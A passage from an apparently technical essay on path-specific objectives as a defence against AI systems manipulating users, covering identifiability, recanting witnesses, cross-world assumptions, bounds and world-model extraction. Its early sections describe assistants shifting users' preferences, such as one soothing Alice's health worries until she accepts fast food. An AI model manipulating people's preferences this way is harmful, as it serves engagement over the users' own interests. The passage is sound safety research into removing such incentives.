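Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would make one self better off without making another worse off. This rule allows influence that all of a person's selves welcome, such as lessons that a pupil enjoys from the start and values afterwards. It forbids both Bob's piano lessons and the conspiracy theories, because his original self objects to them. When selves disagree this sharply, doing nothing may be the only permitted policy.

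Asking people directly which influences they accept might avoid some of this caution. Someone who hates practising may still want to learn to enjoy it, and could say so before the lessons begin. Carroll and colleagues think that models should be able to represent such preferences about one's own preferences, which theirs does only indirectly. An assistant could influence these preferences too, so a person's answer would count most if she gave it before the assistant had much chance to affect her.

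Whether people later regret the result is a less reliable test. Sharma and colleagues treat regret as a sign that influence has gone wrong, and they found users who had sent messages written by Claude and later felt that the words weren't their own. But Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages good habits. She ends up content with fast food and regrets nothing, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

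In practice, whoever draws the causal diagram decides which human reactions count. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and Carroll and colleagues warn that developers' economic interests will often conflict with users' well-being. A company that sells maces, for example, has a financial reason to classify players' opinions of maces as fair to influence.

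## Path effects that experiments cannot measure

Even if everyone agrees on the causal diagram and on which arrows to cut, the designers still have to calculate each action's score, and in most tasks longer than one step, real-world data can't determine it. A path-specific score depends on how a person would respond to one action if part of her were as a different action would have left it. An experiment can show what follows from either action, but not from both for the same person at the same moment.

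Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine its value. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out which path-specific effects are identifiable from experiments. They made generous assumptions: the experimenters know the causal graph, can set any variables to any values, and have as many subjects as they like.

### The recanting witness

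One example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. The drug, the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the painkillers all affect survival directly, but the headaches don't.

Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as many antibiotics as they would have taken without it. To calculate pneumonia's direct effect on survival, they must use the pneumonia patients get with AZT, but to calculate its effect through antibiotics, they must use the pneumonia patients would have had without AZT. No experiment shows how often the same patient would get pneumonia in one case but not the other, so the effect is not identifiable. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers,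 so the calculation uses only one value for headaches.

In general, identification fails when some variable $W$, other than the action itself, meets three conditions:

- a kept path leads from the action to $W$;
- a kept path leads from $W$ to the outcome;
- a cut path also leads from $W$ to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues call $W$ a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They also prove that experiments determine the effect if there is no such variable and each variable has its own independent random input.

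Farquhar and colleagues misplace a negation when they restate this criterion, writing that identification fails when there is "no node" of this kind. In the 2005 paper, identification fails when there is such a node. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion, because they name a recanting witness in their own diagram and correctly infer that the effect is not identifiable.

### Why longer tasks have one

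In a one-step task, the action affects the robust state and the delicate state, and both affect the reward. The designers cut the arrow from the action to the delicate state. That arrow starts at the action itself, so there is no recanting witness.

With a second step, the robust state usually becomes a recanting witness. In the recommender, the witness is the user's loyalty. It affects her visits, which the designers want to count, and her opinions, which they don't. The calculation has to use her new loyalty to predict her visits and her default loyalty to predict her opinions.

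Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. For the recommender, this leaves two measurable alternatives, neither of which the designers want. If they cut the arrow from posts to opinions but keep the one from loyalty to opinions, the system would have an incentive to build loyalty in order to change opinions. If they cut the arrow from posts to loyalty, the system would have no incentive to earn return visits.

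### Two models that fit every experiment

An invented example shows how large the uncertainty can be. A reading service can use its old layout ($X=0$) or a new one ($X=1$). Each user reads either sport ($W=0$) or politics ($W=1$), and whatever she reads becomes her favourite subject $Z$, so $Z=W$. The service's score $Y$ is 1 if she reads outside her favourite subject ($W \neq Z$) and 0 otherwise. The designers treat the favourite subject as delicate, so they cut the arrow from $W$ to $Z$ and take the old layout as the default.

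Let $U$ be a fair coin flip for each user. Two models of her reading are

$$\text{Model 1: } W = U, \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } W = \begin{cases} U & \text{with the old layout}\\ 1-U & \text{with the new layout.}\end{cases}$$

In model 1, nobody responds to the layout. In model 2, the new layout makes every sport reader switch to politics and every politics reader switch to sport.

| What the researchers do | Result in model 1 | Result in model 2 |
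|---|---|---|
| Use either layout | Half read each subject, score 0 | Half read each subject, score 0 |
| Also force what users read | The favourite matches, score 0 | The favourite matches, score 0 |
| Instead force the favourite subject | Half read the other subject, average score ½ | Half read the other subject, average score ½ |
| Force both | Score 1 if they differ, otherwise 0 | Score 1 if they differ, otherwise 0 |
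| **Path-specific effect of the new layout** | **0** | **1** |

In the last row, each user has the favourite subject she would have had with the old layout, which is $U$. With the new layout, a user in model 1 still reads $U$, so the score is 0. A user in model 2 reads the other subject, so the score is 1. The old layout scores 0 in both models.

A trial with a million users would not help, because half of each group would read politics in either model. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe an experiment that would help. Researchers would apply the default treatment, record the variable they want to hold fixed, return each subject to her earlier state, and then apply the new treatment while holding that variable at its recorded value. Nobody can return a person to an earlier state. Showing the same user both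 layouts on successive days is not equivalent, because her coin may land differently on the second day.

The problem can arise even when the layout has a visible effect. Avin and colleagues base their proof on two models in which the action lowers the chance that $W=1$ from two thirds to one third. In one model the action changes $W$ for everybody, and in the other it changes $W$ for only a third of people. If we score these models the same way as the reading service example, the path-specific effect is 1 in the first and ⅓ in the second.

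More experiments might have helped with the system that matched newcomers with opponents carrying maces, since its records lacked only one combination of skill and ranking. They would not help with the reading service, because the experiments in the table already include every combination. Better measurement could still help, because if researchers could find out what each user meant to read before she saw the layout, they would observe $U$ and could check whether she switched. But they would need to measure everything $U$ stands for, including any passing mood that determines what someone reads.

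### Assumptions about two worlds at once

Designers can fill the gap with an assumption about how a person's response to one action relates to her response to another. Robins and Richardson study two assumptions that each make an effect with a recanting witness identifiable:

- The two responses are independent. What a user would read with the old layout then tells us nothing about what she would read with the new one. Half of users would switch, and the path-specific effect would be ½.
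- The action keeps people in the same order. If one user would read more politics than another with the old layout, she would also do so with the new one. Nobody would switch, and the effect would be 0.

Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, but both are wrong if model 2 is true. Robins and Richardson warn against adopting either just to get an answer, because there is "no empirical basis" for choosing between them. The ordering assumption includes linear models as a special case, and Avin and colleagues had already noted that effects in linear models can be identifiable despite a recanting witness.

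Even one-step effects need an assumption of this kind. Suppose a trial compares a political feed with an apolitical one. With the apolitical feed, 10 per cent of users become polarised and 45 per cent click. With the political feed, 60 per cent become polarised, and 80 per cent of the polarised users click compared with 30 per cent of the others. The political feed therefore gets clicks from 60 per cent of users overall, a gain of 15 points. To leave out the effect through opinions, the standard formula combines the click rates for the political feed with the opinions for the apolitical feed:

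$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 - 0.45 = -0.10.$$

The path-specific objective thus prefers the apolitical feed. But the formula assumes that users whom an apolitical feed would polarise are as likely as others to click on a political one, given the same opinions. This is a cross-world independence assumption, because it relates two feeds that no user can see at once. It holds if every variable has its own independent random input, as is usual in structural causal models.

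Robins and Richardson show how the assumption could fail without any experiment on the variables in the diagram revealing it. They imagine a substance in the body that lowers blood pressure unless nicotine blocks that effect, and that promotes heart attacks only when other chemicals in smoke are present. The substance would therefore affect only blood pressure in non-smokers and only heart attacks in ordinary smokers. It would affect both only in people who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. Every comparison of smokers with non-smokers would agree with a diagram that left the substance out, but the formula for the effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure would be wrong.

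The smoking example also suggests a better test. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in smoke affects blood pressure, researchers can measure that effect by giving people nicotine-free cigarettes. This splits the treatment into two parts, so researchers can observe a combination that was previously hypothetical. Decoupled approval similarly splits an agent's decision into an action and a separate query. Splitting works only when people can actually separate the parts of the treatment, and it doesn't remove a recanting witness. If both nicotine and the other chemicals affected some third variable, that variable would still have only one value in each smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes, but the path-specific effect depends on two values.

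### Simulators with a fixed random seed

If the default run and the candidate run share a random seed, a simulator can expose the same user to both actions under the same conditions, which is impossible with a real person. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they say that path-specific objectives are identifiable in simulation. For a game or a toy environment, this solves the problem completely, because the program is the environment the agent acts in.

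For real users, the program is only a model. A programmer who had seen every possible experiment on the reading service could still write either of the two models, because both reproduce all the data. An ordinary coding choice decides between them without anybody noticing. If the code draws one random number per user and has her read politics when it is below ½, the same seed gives the same subject with both layouts, and the effect is 0. If the code draws a fresh number for each layout, the effect averages ½. The first version builds in the ordering assumption, and the second builds in the independence assumption.

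Language models that play users might provide a richer simulator, but designers would have to change what the simulated user sees while holding one of her traits at its default. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They told a model that its user liked or disliked risk, then asked the simulated user to choose, for example, between a bright and a muted phone case. When the prompt also stated a colour preference, changing her attitude to risk noticeably affected the choice in at most 3.6 per cent of 477 test settings. That figure rose to between 38 and 76 per cent, depending on the model, when the prompt said that she had no colour preference.

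These figures are total effects, which include changes in choices along every path. Ren and colleagues could also study individual paths, because researchers can rerun a neural network on the same input with one internal connection blocked. Blocking access to the user's attitude to risk while the models processed the options reduced the unwanted changes by 72 to 88 per cent, but it also weakened the attitude's intended effect on risky choices. Researchers can therefore study paths inside a simulated user, but a real person might respond along different ones.

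### Bounds

Designers can also accept that the data allow a range of answers. Robins and Richardson derive the narrowest possible range for a one-step effect in which the action, the ignored variable and the outcome each take two values. Write $p_z$ for the share of people with $Z=z$ under the default, $m_z$ for the average outcome when people get the new treatment and have $Z=z$, and $m^*$ for the average outcome under the default. The effect then lies between

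$$\sum_{z}\max\{0,\; p_z + m_z - 1\} - m^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z}\min\{p_z,\; m_z\} - m^*.$$

For the political feed, these limits are $0.2 - 0.45 = -0.25$ and $0.4 - 0.45 = -0.05$. The lower limit is the worst case, in which the apolitical feed would polarise exactly the people who would have clicked on a political feed as moderates but not as polarised users. The political feed loses even at the upper limit, so the designers can reject it without any cross-world assumption.

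Bounds are less useful when they overlap for the actions under comparison. For the reading service, the bounds run from 0 to 1, so the designers learn nothing from them. Robins and Richardson's formula also doesn't cover longer tasks, where each extra step adds more combinations that nobody can observe.

### Removing the incentive with a wrong estimate

Farquhar and colleagues mainly reply that even a wrong default removes the incentive, as long as the default doesn't depend on the agent's action. The designers of the reading service could assign each user a favourite subject at random, in the proportions that the old layout produces. Both layouts would then score ½ in both models. The service would have no incentive to change anybody's favourite subject, and the designers would need only the proportions, which they can measure in a trial of the old layout.

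Farquhar and colleagues' formula for a simulated default policy works like this if the designers take it literally, because it draws the delicate state from a probability distribution. But the result is no longer the path-specific effect as Pearl defined it. Robins and Richardson make a similar objection to a measurable direct effect that Didelez and colleagues proposed, in which researchers assign the intermediate variable at random. They say it has the same name as the natural direct effect but is a different quantity.

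The substitute loses the connection between a user's assumed tastes and everything else about her. If model 2 is true, the new layout has a path-specific score of 1 and the old one 0, but the service treats them as equally good. Taylor's rule had the same flaw in the coin-toss example. The designers keep the guarantee about incentives but get worse decisions, and they can't find out how much worse, because that depends on the quantity they couldn't measure.

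### Whether the agent already knows

A capable agent may understand its users better than its designers do, so perhaps the designers could extract the missing numbers from the agent. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. For example, suppose a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can make good decisions at once only if she knows how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

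The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by mixing two interventions in varying proportions and finding the mixture at which the agent switches decisions. At that point both decisions have the same expected utility, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole model. If the agent's decisions are slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered model are also small.

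The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, such as diagnosis, so it excludes recommenders. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to tasks in which the decision does affect the environment.

This extension would still not give designers the path-specific score. Causal questions have three levels: what tends to occur together, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened to the same person if we had acted differently. Richens and Everitt show that we can answer all questions at the first two levels from a robust agent's behaviour. The two models of the reading service predict the same results for every intervention, so the same decision is best in both, whatever changes the agent has to adapt to. An agent could therefore adapt perfectly without knowing which model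 is true. If it did have a view about who switches subject, its success at the task would not be evidence that the view was right.

Richens and Everitt suggest that the causal models inside capable agents could support formal work on incentives, deception and harm. That seems justified where the work needs only the effects of interventions, but a path-specific score with a recanting witness requires counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

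Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Here the agent's actions do change the world. The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its first move which one is more likely to succeed. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for goals with up to $n$ stages, its choices reveal each transition probability $P$ to within

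$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 101 stages and $\delta = 0.1$, for instance, they determine a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.075. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their method recovered a fairly accurate model of it, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

They list path-specific objectives among the safety proposals that need an accurate predictive model, and suggest extracting one from the agent. Designers could use such a model to work out how often users end up with each taste under a default policy, which is enough to compute the substitute score with randomly assigned tastes. But transition probabilities don't determine which users would have switched, and they note that simulating counterfactual histories takes "additional structural assumptions". The theorem also assumes that the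 agent observes the whole state of the world, whereas a recommender sees a user's clicks and has to infer her opinions.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not reveal anything about its environment's transition probabilities. Designers who use myopic training to remove an agent's long-term incentives therefore can't count on extracting a world model from it.
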